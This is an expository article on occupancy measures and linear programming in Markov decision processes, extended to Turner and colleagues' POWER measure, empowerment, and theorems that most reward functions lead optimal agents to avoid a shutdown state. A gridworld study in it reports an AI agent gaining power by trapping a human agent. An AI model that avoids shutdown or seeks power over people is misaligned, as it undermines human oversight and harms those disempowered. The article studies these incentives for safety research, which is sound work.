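# State visitation distributions in the analysis of agent incentives and power

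## What is a state visitation distribution, and how does it make planning a linear program?

A state visitation distribution gives the share of an agent's time spent in each state of its environment when it behaves in a given way, with later moments counting for less than earlier ones. Operations researchers developed the idea around 1960 while working on how much stock a firm should hold. It is now a standard tool of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. Safety researchers use it to study such agents' incentives, for example whether an agent would let people switch it off or what happens when its reward is slightly wrong.

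State visitation distributions are useful mostly because they simplify the mathematics. Each choice an agent makes changes which choices come next, so it is awkward to reason about all possible behaviours at once. The agent's total reward, however, is just a sum of its visits to each state, weighted by that state's reward, and the possible visitation distributions in a given environment form a convex solid with flat faces. Finding the best behaviour is therefore a linear program, a type of problem with a mature theory and fast solvers.

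### The model, and a small example

The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a reward r(s,a) for each state and action, starting probabilities μ(s), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state, and a deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The policies here depend only on the current state, because an agent that only maximises discounted reward gains nothing by also using its past.

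Discounting means a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead keeps about a third of its weight. Discounting also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The value of a policy at state s is the total discounted reward it collects on average from s onward. Averaging this value over the starting states, weighted by their probabilities, gives the policy's expected return.

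An environment with four states, Start, Off, A and B, can illustrate nearly everything that follows. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The agent begins in Start and must move immediately to either Off or A. If it enters Off, which can represent shutdown, it stays there forever. From A it can stay or move to B, and from B it can stay or move back to A. Every move succeeds. The example doesn't need rewards yet, because visits depend only on the environment and the policy.

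### Counting visits

Write sₜ and aₜ for the state and action at step t. The visit distribution of a policy is

d(s) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s),

and its occupancy measure makes the same count for each pair of a state and an action:

x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

Summing x(s,a) over actions gives d(s), and splitting d(s) among actions according to the policy gives x(s,a) = π(a|s) d(s). The factor 1−γ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

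In the four-state example, the weights are 0.1 for step 0, 0.09 for step 1, 0.081 for step 2 and so on. Every policy spends step 0 in Start, so Start always gets 0.1. If the agent then goes to Off, Off gets the remaining 0.9. If it goes to A and then stays in B, A gets only the 0.09 from step 1 and B gets the other 0.81. If it alternates between A and B forever, A gets the weights of steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, which sum to 0.09/0.19.

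| Behaviour | Start | Off | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Off | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to A and stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Go on to B and stay | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Alternate between A and B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.426 |

The weights (1−γ)γᵗ form a probability distribution over time steps, the geometric distribution. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes the occupancy measure as the result of averaging over a time step drawn from this distribution. For γ = 0.9, if someone rolls a ten-sided die at every step and stops the process on a one, d(s) is also the probability that the process stops in s.

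Papers differ in how they scale visit distributions. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) leaves out the factor 1−γ, so its distributions sum to 1/(1−γ), and the one for going on to B would be (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1). The choice makes no substantive difference, but numbers from the two conventions differ by a factor of ten at γ = 0.9.

The reason for counting visits in this particular way shows up when one writes out the expected return, which Neu, in *Reinforcement Learning via Linear Programming*, a set of lecture slides, does line by line. Start with the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)]. Move the expectation inside the sum over time, and write each step's expected reward as a sum over state-action pairs, Σ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a). Then swap the two sums, so that the sum over time sits inside. (The sums converge because γ is below 1,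 which makes the swap legitimate.) What multiplies r(s,a) is now exactly the discounted count of visits to that pair, and so

expected return = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) / (1−γ), summed over all pairs (s,a).

A policy's return is the inner product of its occupancy measure x and the reward vector r, the sum of each occupancy multiplied by the corresponding reward. The environment's dynamics and the agent's choices affect the return only through x, while the goal affects it only through r. Anyone who knows a policy's occupancy measure can therefore compute its return under a new reward without further simulation, which is very useful when considering many possible rewards at once.

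Suppose each step in Off gives a reward of 0.5, each step in B gives 1, and steps in Start and A give 0. Going to Off scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Staying in A scores 0, going on to B and staying there scores 0.81, and alternating between A and B scores 0.426. The best score is therefore 0.81, and dividing it by 1−γ gives an expected return of 8.1.

### A linear program over values

The textbook route to the best policy does not mention visits at all. Let V(s) now stand for the highest value that any policy attains from s. Richard Bellman's optimality equation, from the 1950s, ties these numbers together:

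V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ], with the sum over next states s′.

The best an agent can do from s is to take the action with the highest total of immediate reward and discounted value afterwards. Because of the maximum, the equation is not linear. But the largest item in a list is also the smallest number that is at least as large as every item, and this allows one to replace the maximum with a set of inequalities, one for each state and action:

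minimise (1−γ) Σ μ(s) V(s)

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) for every s and a.

Any V that satisfies all the Bellman inequalities equals or exceeds the optimal value in every state. Minimising lowers V as far as the inequalities allow. In the four-state example with the rewards above, staying in B requires V(B) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(B), so V(B) ≥ 10. Crossing from A to B requires V(A) ≥ 0.9 V(B), so V(A) ≥ 9, and going from Start to A requires V(Start) ≥ 0.9 V(A), so V(Start) ≥ 8.1. The minimum is 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.81, the same score that the visit count gave for going on to B.

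### The same program over visits

Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with one unknown for each constraint of the original and one constraint for each of its unknowns. Wang, Bowling and Schuurmans, in *Dual Representations for Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning*, derive the dual in the normalised form used here. Attach to each Bellman inequality a multiplier x(s,a) ≥ 0, a rate at which violating it costs something, and add these costs to the objective:

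(1−γ) Σ μ(s) V(s) + Σ x(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s) ].

V is now free to take any value. If the terms that multiply some V(s) did not cancel, one could push the expression down without limit by making that V(s) huge or hugely negative. So they have to cancel, and writing out the cancellation for each state gives the flow constraints. What is left of the expression is Σ x(s,a) r(s,a). The dual is therefore

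maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σₐ x(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) for every s, and x(s,a) ≥ 0,

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′,a′).

The multipliers are occupancies. Each flow constraint sets the visits to s equal to the share of visits that begin there plus the discounted visits that flow in from all states, including s itself. For the policy that goes on to B, the constraint at A is 0.09 = 0.9 × 0.1, since the only inflow comes from Start. At B it is 0.81 = 0.9 × (0.09 + 0.81), because B receives visits from A and from itself. Milosevic and Scherf derive the flow constraints directly, by separating step 0 from the rest of the sum that defines the occupancy measure. The remaining steps are the same sum, shifted by one step and multiplied by γ. Adding up the constraints over all states gives Σx = (1−γ) + γ Σx, so Σx = 1 without a separate constraint.

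For linear programs of this kind, the two optimal scores are equal (both are 0.81 in the example). The programs are also linked through shadow prices. A constraint's shadow price, a term from economics, is how much the optimal objective would rise if the constraint's right-hand side increased by one unit. The shadow price of a state's flow constraint is the state's value, which counts the reward from an extra visit to that state and from the later visits it leads to. In the example, suppose an extra 0.01 visits enter at A. They pass through A once and continue to B, where they produce another 0.09 visits, each worth 1. The objective rises by 0.09, so V(A) is 0.09 / 0.01 = 9.

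Each occupancy x(s,a) is paired with one Bellman inequality, and at the optimum x(s,a) can be positive only where that inequality holds with equality. An optimal agent therefore uses an action only if no other action in that state is worth more. Going from Start to Off is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while the value at Start is 8.1, so the inequality is slack by 3.6 and the action's occupancy is zero. If Off gave a reward of 0.9 per step, it would be worth 9, the same as A, and any split between the two at Start would be optimal.

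The program over values can fail to determine the value of a state that the optimal policy never visits. In the example, all the starting weight is on Start, so the program minimizes only V(Start). V(Off) can then be anything from 5, its true value, to 9, above which it would raise V(Start). This is why Wang and colleagues require a positive starting weight on every state when they equate the program's solution with the optimal values. In the example, even a small weight on Off would be enough to make V(Off) equal 5.

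### Recovering the policy

A solution to the program over visits is a table of numbers, and an agent needs instructions. The conversion is a division:

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / Σₐ′ x(s,a′).

Any table x ≥ 0 that satisfies the flow constraints, optimal or not, can be converted into a policy π. The probability that π takes action a in state s is the fraction of visits to s in which a is taken. Substituting π back into the constraints leaves one linear equation per state for the visit distribution. When γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution, which is the visit distribution that π produces. So a table x ≥ 0 satisfies the flow constraints exactly when it is the occupancy measure of some policy.

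*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives this formula with a mistaken extra factor of (1−γ) in front of the fraction. The paper uses unnormalised occupancies, but normalising them would not change their ratio. With the extra factor, the action probabilities in a state would sum to 1−γ, or 0.1 in the example, instead of 1.

If the agent never visits s, the fraction is 0/0 and the policy there can be anything, which Neu lists among the drawbacks of the approach. Policies that differ only in states they never reach have identical occupancy measures. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) has to account for this when counting policies in problems with a fixed end date. The four-state example has eight deterministic policies, with two choices in each of Start, A and B. Four of them go to Off and differ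 only in what they would have done in A and B. Two more go to A and stay, and differ only in what they would have done in B. The eight policies therefore produce only the four behaviours in the table above.

### The shape of what is possible

The flow constraints are linear equations, and the conditions x(s,a) ≥ 0 are linear inequalities. The tables that satisfy all of them form a convex polytope (a bounded solid with flat faces, in any number of dimensions) called the occupancy polytope. A reward function defines a direction in the space that contains the polytope, and planning means finding the point of the polytope furthest in that direction.

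How many dimensions does the polytope have? With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are |S||A| unknowns and |S| flow equations. The equations are independent of one another when γ is below 1. (Keep one action per state and the equations determine the visits uniquely, which they could not do if one of them were redundant.) That leaves

|S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A|−1)

dimensions, the same as the number of free choices in a policy, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1 and so leave |A|−1 of them free. In their main text Karwowski and colleagues state the dimension as |S|(|A|−1), while the proof in their appendix has "at most", and the more careful wording is right in general. If no policy can reach some state, all its entries stay at zero and the polytope loses the corresponding dimensions. The count survives a change of setting. In problems that maximise long-run average reward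 with no discounting, one flow equation becomes redundant, but one then has to impose by hand that the visits sum to 1, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) arrives at |S| independent equations again.

When states offer different numbers of actions, as in the four-state example, the polytope's dimension is the number of state-action pairs minus the number of states. Start, A and B have two actions each and Off has one, so there are seven pairs and four states, which gives three dimensions. The polytope is a tetrahedron whose four corners are the four behaviours in the table.

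*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the vertices of the set of occupancy measures are exactly the measures of deterministic policies. For each vertex, some reward function has that vertex as its only optimum. Every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so the vertex must be the measure of a deterministic policy. Conversely, suppose a deterministic policy's measure were a weighted average of two different measures, with positive weights. Both must assign zero to any action the deterministic policy avoids, because they are nonnegative and their average there is zero. Their policies would then take the same actions as the deterministic policy in every state they reach, so all three measures would be equal, which contradicts the assumption that the two were different.

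Every other occupancy measure is a weighted average of the corners, which are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. To prove this, Karwowski and colleagues start with the occupancy measure of a randomising policy and choose a deterministic policy that uses only actions the randomising one also uses. They subtract the largest multiple of the deterministic policy's measure that leaves no entry negative, which reduces some entry to zero, and rescale the remainder so that it is an occupancy measure again. Each round leaves a measure that uses fewer actions, so after finitely many rounds only the measure of a deterministic policy remains.

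In the example, the blend is not always the obvious one. Suppose the agent goes to A and there flips a fair coin at every step, staying on heads and crossing to B for good on tails. It has 0.164 of its visits in A and 0.736 in B. Half of the visits to A, about 0.082, go with staying. The policy that always stays in A has 0.9 in that entry, so subtracting 1/11 of that policy's visits brings the entry to zero and leaves 10/11 of the visits of the policy that goes on to B. Flipping a fair coin at every step therefore produces the same visits as choosing once, at the start, between staying forever with probability 1/11 and going on to B with probability 10/11. Only averaging two policies' visits, not their action probabilities, averages their returns.

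This difference matters for learning algorithms because most of them adjust action probabilities, or the parameters of a neural network that outputs them, and the return is a curved function of either. Milosevic and Scherf stress that for neural networks the map from parameters to occupancies is highly non-convex, so the polytope's flat geometry does not carry over to the space where training takes place. The polytope describes the outcomes that training could reach, but does not guarantee that training will reach the best of them.

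A linear function on a polytope attains its maximum at a corner, so some deterministic policy is always optimal, and randomising is optimal only where there is a tie (an added limit on visits can change this). With |A| actions in each of |S| states, there are |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies, so there can be a great many corners. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) contains a construction in which an opening move leads at random to one of m states, with probabilities proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on, and in each state the agent chooses between a payoff of 0 and a payoff of 1. Each combination of choices gives a different expected total, just as each string of binary digits represents a different number. Twenty such states give 1,048,576 distinct totals and therefore as many corners. The linear program avoids listing the corners by working from the equations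 and inequalities, whose number grows only in proportion to the number of state-action pairs.

For large problems, the program can still have too many variables, since a robot or a game can have more states than anyone could list. Researchers have looked for structure in these problems that allows a smaller program. An early example is *Linear Programming Solutions for Separable Markovian Decision Problems*, which shows that for one class of problems, a program with about 3N variables can replace the usual one with N².

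If we count only visits to states, by summing over actions, the tetrahedron flattens into a triangle with corners at (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.09, 0.81). Alternating between A and B was a corner of the tetrahedron, but it now lies on the edge of the triangle between staying in A and going on to B and staying there. No reward that depends only on the state can make alternating the single best behaviour, because one end of that edge always does at least as well. That takes a reward that also depends on the action, such as a reward for crossing between A and B.

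### Where the formulation came from

The central idea appeared in a working paper by the economist Alan Manne, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models* (1959). Its unknowns are the joint probabilities that a system is in state i while the decision-maker takes decision j. These are occupancies, though Manne didn't call them that. He considered an infinite horizon and used average rather than discounted costs. The journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), published in Management Science, works through an inventory control problem. Manne was cautious about whether the method would compute faster than Bellman's, but thought the link between dynamic and linear programming was interesting in any case. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a note printed directly after his article, used general properties of linear programs to prove that some optimal solution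 requires no randomising. F. d'Epenoux treated the discounted case, which is the one that matters here, in 1960. The English paper, d'Epenoux's *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem* (1963), combines dynamic and linear programming for problems in which later costs count for less.

Later readers learned this material from two books. Martin Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994) contains the theorem authors now usually cite for the match between policies and solutions of the flow constraints. Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) starts from the set of achievable occupation measures and uses it to turn problems with cost limits into linear programs. Researchers still use the formulation. For example, Liu and Li (2026), in *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, define transformations between decision problems directly on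 their sets of occupancy measures, whereas earlier work defined them on states and actions.

Reinforcement learning researchers were slower to use the duality. They knew of it when Wang and colleagues wrote, but had seldom built algorithms on it. Wang and colleagues' paper rewrites the standard algorithms one by one with visit distributions in place of values. The visit distribution from the starting state is enough to score a policy but not to improve it. An agent in the four-state example that always goes on to B never visits Off, so its visit distribution doesn't show what would follow if it did. Wang and colleagues therefore keep one visit distribution for every possible starting state, stacked as the rows of a matrix. This matrix is a variant of what the neuroscientist Peter Dayan had named the successor representation. For the policy that goes on to B, the row for Start is (0.1, 0,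 0.09, 0.81), the row for Off is (0, 1, 0, 0), the row for A is (0, 0, 0.1, 0.9) and the row for B is (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying each row by the rewards and dividing by 1−γ gives 8.1, 5, 9 and 10 as the policy's values in the four states. A's value is higher than Off's, which is enough to confirm that the agent is right to leave Start for A.

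## How can an agent's power be defined from the visits open to it?

On one common view, power is the ability to achieve goals in general. Money gives people power because it helps them get most things they might want, and someone tied to a chair has little power because they can achieve few goals. Turner and colleagues apply this view to an agent in an MDP. They treat each reward function as a possible goal and ask how well the agent could do under it from a given state. They call the average over many reward functions the state's POWER.

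### From available visits to POWER

Let F(s) be the set of visit distributions that the agent's policies can produce when they start in state s, and let rewards depend only on the state. The highest value attainable from s under reward r is then

V_r(s) = max f·r / (1−γ), over all f in F(s),

where f·r is the inner product of visits and rewards. The same F(s) serves for every goal. In the four-state example, F(Off) contains a single distribution, with all visits in Off. From A the agent can keep all its visits in A, or it can go to B and stay, which puts 0.1 of them in A and 0.9 in B. Everything else in F(A) is a blend of these two.

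When each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1], V_r(s) averages 5 for Off and 6.5 for A. From Off, the agent collects the same reward forever, worth 10 × 1/2 = 5 on average. From A, it collects A's reward on the first step and the larger of A's and B's rewards on every later step. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the total is 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5.

This average has two defects as a measure of power. It includes the reward of the current state, which the agent receives whatever it does. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the two numbers would be 50 and 66.5, although the agent's options are the same as before. Turner and colleagues therefore define

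POWER(s) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V_r(s) − r(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting r(s) leaves only rewards from the next step onward. Their weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on add up to γ/(1−γ), and the factor in front rescales them to sum to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per step, on the same scale as the rewards themselves. It is (5 − 0.5)/9 = 1/2 at Off and (6.5 − 0.5)/9 = 2/3 at A, and these two values are the same for every γ. B also has 2/3. Start has about 0.738, slightly less than the 3/4 that the largest of three draws would average, because B is an extra step away.

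When every state's reward has the same distribution, the corrections do not change the ranking of states. When the distributions differ, the subtraction can matter, because without it a state that gave a large reward once and then led straight to Off could outrank A.

A state's POWER can still depend on how patient the agent is. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, the agent must wait one step in one state before choosing among three places to settle, while in another state it can choose between two places immediately. With uniform rewards, the waiting state has POWER 1/2 + γ/4 and the other has 2/3, so the waiting state has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3.

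### Bounds and reversible moves

Since POWER is a weighted average of future rewards, it cannot exceed the expected value of the largest reward in the environment. With n states and uniform rewards, this bound is n/(n+1), or 0.8 in the four-state example. A state reaches the bound if the agent can get from it to any state in one step and stay there. A state with only one available visit distribution, such as Off, has POWER equal to the mean reward. When all rewards have the same distribution, this is the lowest POWER a state can have.

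States that can reach each other have nearly equal POWER. Suppose the agent can move from s to s′ in one step, and back again, without fail. From s it always has the option of going to s′ and then doing whatever it would have done there. That costs it one step, so

POWER(s) ≥ (1−γ) E[r(s′)] + γ POWER(s′).

With rewards between 0 and 1, POWER(s) can therefore fall short of POWER(s′) by at most 1−γ. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two differ by at most 0.1 when γ = 0.9 and by at most 0.01 when γ = 0.99. For states k steps apart, the limit is 1−γᵏ, which also shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. So a very far-sighted agent can gain or lose much POWER only through moves it cannot reverse, such as going from Start to Off.

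### Power-seeking as a comparison

Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking more POWER than another in the same state if it leads, on average, to a next state with more POWER. At Start, going to A seeks more POWER than going to Off, because A has a POWER of 2/3 and Off has 1/2. Both moves reduce the agent's POWER from 0.738, so a definition that required POWER to rise would count neither as power-seeking.

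The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which, for an agent with γ close to 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3. The agent can reach three final states by going north and only two of them by going north-east, but it reaches those two sooner by going north-east. Going north is therefore optimal only when the best final state is the one that can't be reached by going north-east, which is the case for a third of reward functions.

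The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy for any reward, which gives odd results when good actions are hard to find. We wouldn't normally say that lottery ticket buyers have the power to win, even though some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues describe a state with an astronomical number of actions, of which one leads to a first final state, one to a second, and all the rest to a third. At another state, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. For γ near 1 and uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 at the first state and 2/3 at the second. But an agent that hasn't found the two rare actions gets only 1/2 on average from the first state, so it would do better at the second. Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would use for each reward.

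### The choice of reward distribution

POWER depends heavily on which rewards one averages over. If Off's reward is uniform on [0.5,1] instead of [0,1], Off has POWER 0.75, more than A and B, which still have 2/3. If Off's reward is always 1 and every other state's is 0, Off has POWER 1 and A and B have none. But Off can never have more POWER than Start, because an agent in Start can go to Off in one step. Turner and colleagues' theorems about most reward functions are partly a response to this dependence, as they compare distributions that differ only in which states get which rewards.

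*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) criticizes POWER for needing such a distribution and for mixing control with luck. A state that gives the agent high reward regardless of its actions has high POWER, even though the agent controls nothing there. Off, with a POWER of 0.75, is an example. We can easily remove the luck by subtracting the best average reward the agent could secure if it had to choose a policy before learning its reward function. That leaves 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 at Off and 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 at A. But the result still depends on the distribution, and I doubt that any measure based on average reward could avoid this.

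### POWER in gridworlds

In larger environments, one can estimate POWER by sampling many reward functions, computing the best policy for each and averaging the results. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, did this for a maze with 31 open cells. With one agent and γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, where the agent has the most immediate options. For far-sighted agents, POWER peaked at cells near the centre of the maze. These peaks are low in absolute terms because the agent can undo every move, so at γ = 0.99 neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01.

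They then put two agents in the maze, one representing a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. For each sampled pair of reward functions, they trained the human agent first, froze its policy, and trained the AI agent against it. The AI agent's POWER fits the original definition, because a human with a fixed policy is part of the environment. The human agent's POWER is the average value of policies that were optimal before the AI agent learned but may not be optimal afterward.

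The two agents' rewards were statistically independent, but across the states of the maze their POWERs were negatively correlated:

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Harris and simonsdsuo call this being "instrumentally misaligned by default". Surprisingly, the correlation is negative even when the agents can pass through each other. In one comparison at γ = 0.1, the human agent's POWER was 0.680 with the AI agent in a corridor and 0.653 with it at a junction. This happens because the reward functions assign a separate reward to each of the 961 combinations of positions. A typical human goal therefore depends as much on the AI agent's position as on the human agent's, and an AI agent with more options can do more to interfere with it. If the human agent's reward depended only on its own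 position, an AI agent that could not block its movement would have no effect on its POWER.

Forbidding the agents to share a cell had opposite effects at the two discount factors. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when next to each other, so their interests became slightly more similar. With γ = 0.99, the AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared rather abruptly as the researchers raised γ above about 0.9.

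### Empowerment

Empowerment, an older measure from information theory, does not use rewards. It is the capacity, in bits, of the channel from the agent's actions to the state n steps later. This is how much an observer could learn about the actions from the later state alone if the agent chose them to be as informative as possible. In a deterministic environment, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. Off therefore has 0 bits and A has 1. Start has 1 bit for n = 1 and log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits for larger n.

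Here empowerment agrees with POWER about Off and A, but Turner and colleagues' appendix gives cases where they disagree. A minimal version of one such case has two intermediate states and two final states. From state X, the agent's first move fixes both its intermediate and its final state. From state Y, it can choose either intermediate state and then either final state. The agent can reach two states at every step from either X or Y, so both have 1 bit of empowerment for every n. But an agent at Y can always reach both the better intermediate state and the better final state, while an agent at X may have to choose between them. With uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.651 at X and 0.667 at Y.

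Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the capacity from actions to whole trajectories might fix this. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a definition of this type, which gives X 1 bit and Y 2 bits.

Another complaint in the appendix is that n is arbitrary, and that in some environments empowerment keeps changing between even and odd n. Recent work replaces the fixed n with a random stopping time, so that the later state is a draw from the visit distribution. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that this version measures the size of F(s) as the radius of the smallest ball containing it. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart from samples. In the four-state example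 the radius is 0 bits at Off, 0.76 at A and 1.29 at Start. The value at A is below 1 bit because some of the visits counted are to A itself, whatever the agent does. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) makes the same correction as POWER by starting the count one step later, which gives A exactly 1 bit.

POWER and this form of empowerment both measure the set F(s). POWER averages how far the set extends in the directions that random rewards define, and empowerment measures how distinguishable its members are. Ji and colleagues show that when rewards are independent Gaussians with mean zero, scaled to the number of states, the average best return, f·r, is at least about half the empowerment in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). At A, this bound is 0.26 and the actual average is 1.02.

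Even with a bound of this kind, the two measures can rank states differently, as an example from Ji and colleagues shows. Suppose one state lets the agent choose reliably between two places to settle. Another lets it aim at any of three, but it reaches its target only 80% of the time and otherwise lands in one of the other two at random. The reliable state has 1 bit of empowerment over where the agent ends up, and the unreliable one has 0.66 bits. With uniform rewards, their POWERs are 0.667 and 0.675, so the order is reversed. The gap can be much larger if rewards vary mostly in ways the agent cannot control. In continuous environments, an agent may be able to reach any number of distinguishable outcomes that lie so close together that a smooth reward barely differs between them.

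Computing empowerment exactly requires a search over all policies. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) distinguishes this "potential" empowerment, which scores a state, from the "effective" empowerment of a particular set of policies. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) approximates potential empowerment from recorded transitions by improving a set of policies to maximize their effective empowerment.

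The choice of measure matters if an AI system is supposed to preserve people's power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures a person's power by how likely they are to attain each of many possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant maximising empowerment instead can prefer an interface with many irrelevant controls to one that lets the person attain every goal they might have. In their simulations of random one-step environments, the measures they compared were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

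They also consider an interface rewired so that each button produces the wrong outcome. An observer can still infer from the outcome which goal the person was pursuing, but the person never achieves it. POWER would not reflect this problem either, because it assumes an optimal agent, who would press a different button.

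## Why do most reward functions favour keeping options open?

An agent in Start can shut down in one way and stay on in several. Someone who didn't know its reward function would probably expect it to stay on, since the highest reward is more likely to be in A or B than in Off. Turner and colleagues proved theorems that make this intuition precise. Like POWER, the theorems compare sets of visit distributions, but they count reward functions instead of averaging over them, so their conclusions don't depend on one chosen distribution of rewards. In this section, rewards depend only on the state.

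### Which options count

Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution dominated if no reward function makes it strictly better than all the others available. Alternating between A and B is one example. In their food analogy, taking half chocolate and half bananas is never strictly best if each has a fixed value. Losing all its dominated visit distributions would not change an agent's optimal value under any reward function. From Start, three distributions are non-dominated: going to Off, going to A and staying, and going on to B and staying.

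Turner and colleagues compare the options that two moves leave open by relabelling states. Only one visit distribution, (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0), begins with the move to Off. Swapping its entries for Off and A gives (0.1, 0, 0.9, 0), the distribution for going to A and staying there. The set of distributions that begin with the move to A therefore contains a copy of the set for the move to Off. In general, one set contains a copy of another if some swap of states turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. A swap can exchange many pairs of states at once. For example, if a robot can enter either of two identical rooms, a swap could exchange every position in one room with the same position in the other.

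The relation doesn't hold in reverse here, because two non-dominated distributions begin with the move to A, and no relabelling can map both into a one-member set.

### Swapping rewards

Suppose some reward function r makes going to Off strictly best. Then r(Off) must be greater than r(A), because otherwise the agent would do at least as well by staying in A. If we swap the rewards of Off and A, then in terms of the original r, staying in A scores 0.1 r(Start) + 0.9 r(Off) and going to Off scores 0.1 r(Start) + 0.9 r(A). The first score is larger, so staying on is now strictly best.

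Swapping the same two rewards again restores the original reward function, so the swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each reward function that makes Off strictly best therefore has its own partner that makes staying on strictly best.

The partners have the same four rewards in a different order. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions obtained by reordering its rewards. The orbit has 24 members if the four rewards are distinct, and four if three are 0 and one is 1. Because of the partners, staying on wins for at least as many reward functions as Off does in every orbit.

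In the theorems, a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly satisfy it as strictly reverse it. Ties are not counted. Counting within each orbit avoids having to choose a distribution over the infinitely many reward functions.

When γ is close to 1, the extra step before B hardly matters, and Start's reward never affects the choice. Shutting off is therefore optimal only if Off has the highest reward of the three states other than Start. If all the rewards are distinct, this happens in 8 of their 24 permutations, and staying on is optimal in the other 16.

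At γ = 0.9, keeping options open may not be optimal for a majority of reward permutations. One example uses the rewards 0, 0.95, 0.997 and 1. When A has the lowest reward of the three states after Start, Off the middle one and B the highest, the agent must spend a step in A to reach B. With these numbers, it loses more reward in that step than it gains from B's slightly higher reward, so Off is optimal. Off is also optimal whenever it has the highest reward, which brings its total to 12 of the 24 permutations, an even split that "most" allows.

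When rewards are independent and uniform on [0,1], the optimal value at A averages 6.5, or 0.65 per step. The chance that r(Off) falls below a given number between 0 and 1 is the number itself, so staying on is optimal with probability 0.65. For other discount factors, this probability is 1/2 + γ/6. It rises to 2/3 as γ approaches 1 and falls to 1/2 as γ approaches 0, where the agent considers only its next state and B no longer matters.

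### The theorems for discounted reward

Turner and colleagues also define orbits for distributions over reward functions, by permuting which state gets which reward distribution. This deals with the awkward case in which Off has more POWER than A because its reward is uniform on [0.5,1] and every other state's is uniform on [0,1]. The orbit of this distribution has four members, one for each state that could have the higher range. If A or B has it, A's POWER is 0.792 and Off's is 0.5. If Start has it, A's POWER is 0.667 and Off's is 0.5. A therefore has more POWER than Off in three of the four members.

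Proposition 6.6 generalises this result. If the visit distributions available from state s contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of bounded rewards, at every discount factor γ. If s also has non-dominated visit distributions outside the copy, and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, then it is not the case that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most distributions of bounded rewards.

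The proof again uses a swap. If Off has more POWER than A, exchanging the two states' rewards gives A more POWER than Off. After the exchange, Off's POWER is the mean of A's old reward, which is at most A's old POWER and therefore less than Off's old POWER. Off's old POWER is the mean of the reward A now has, and A's new POWER is at least that mean.

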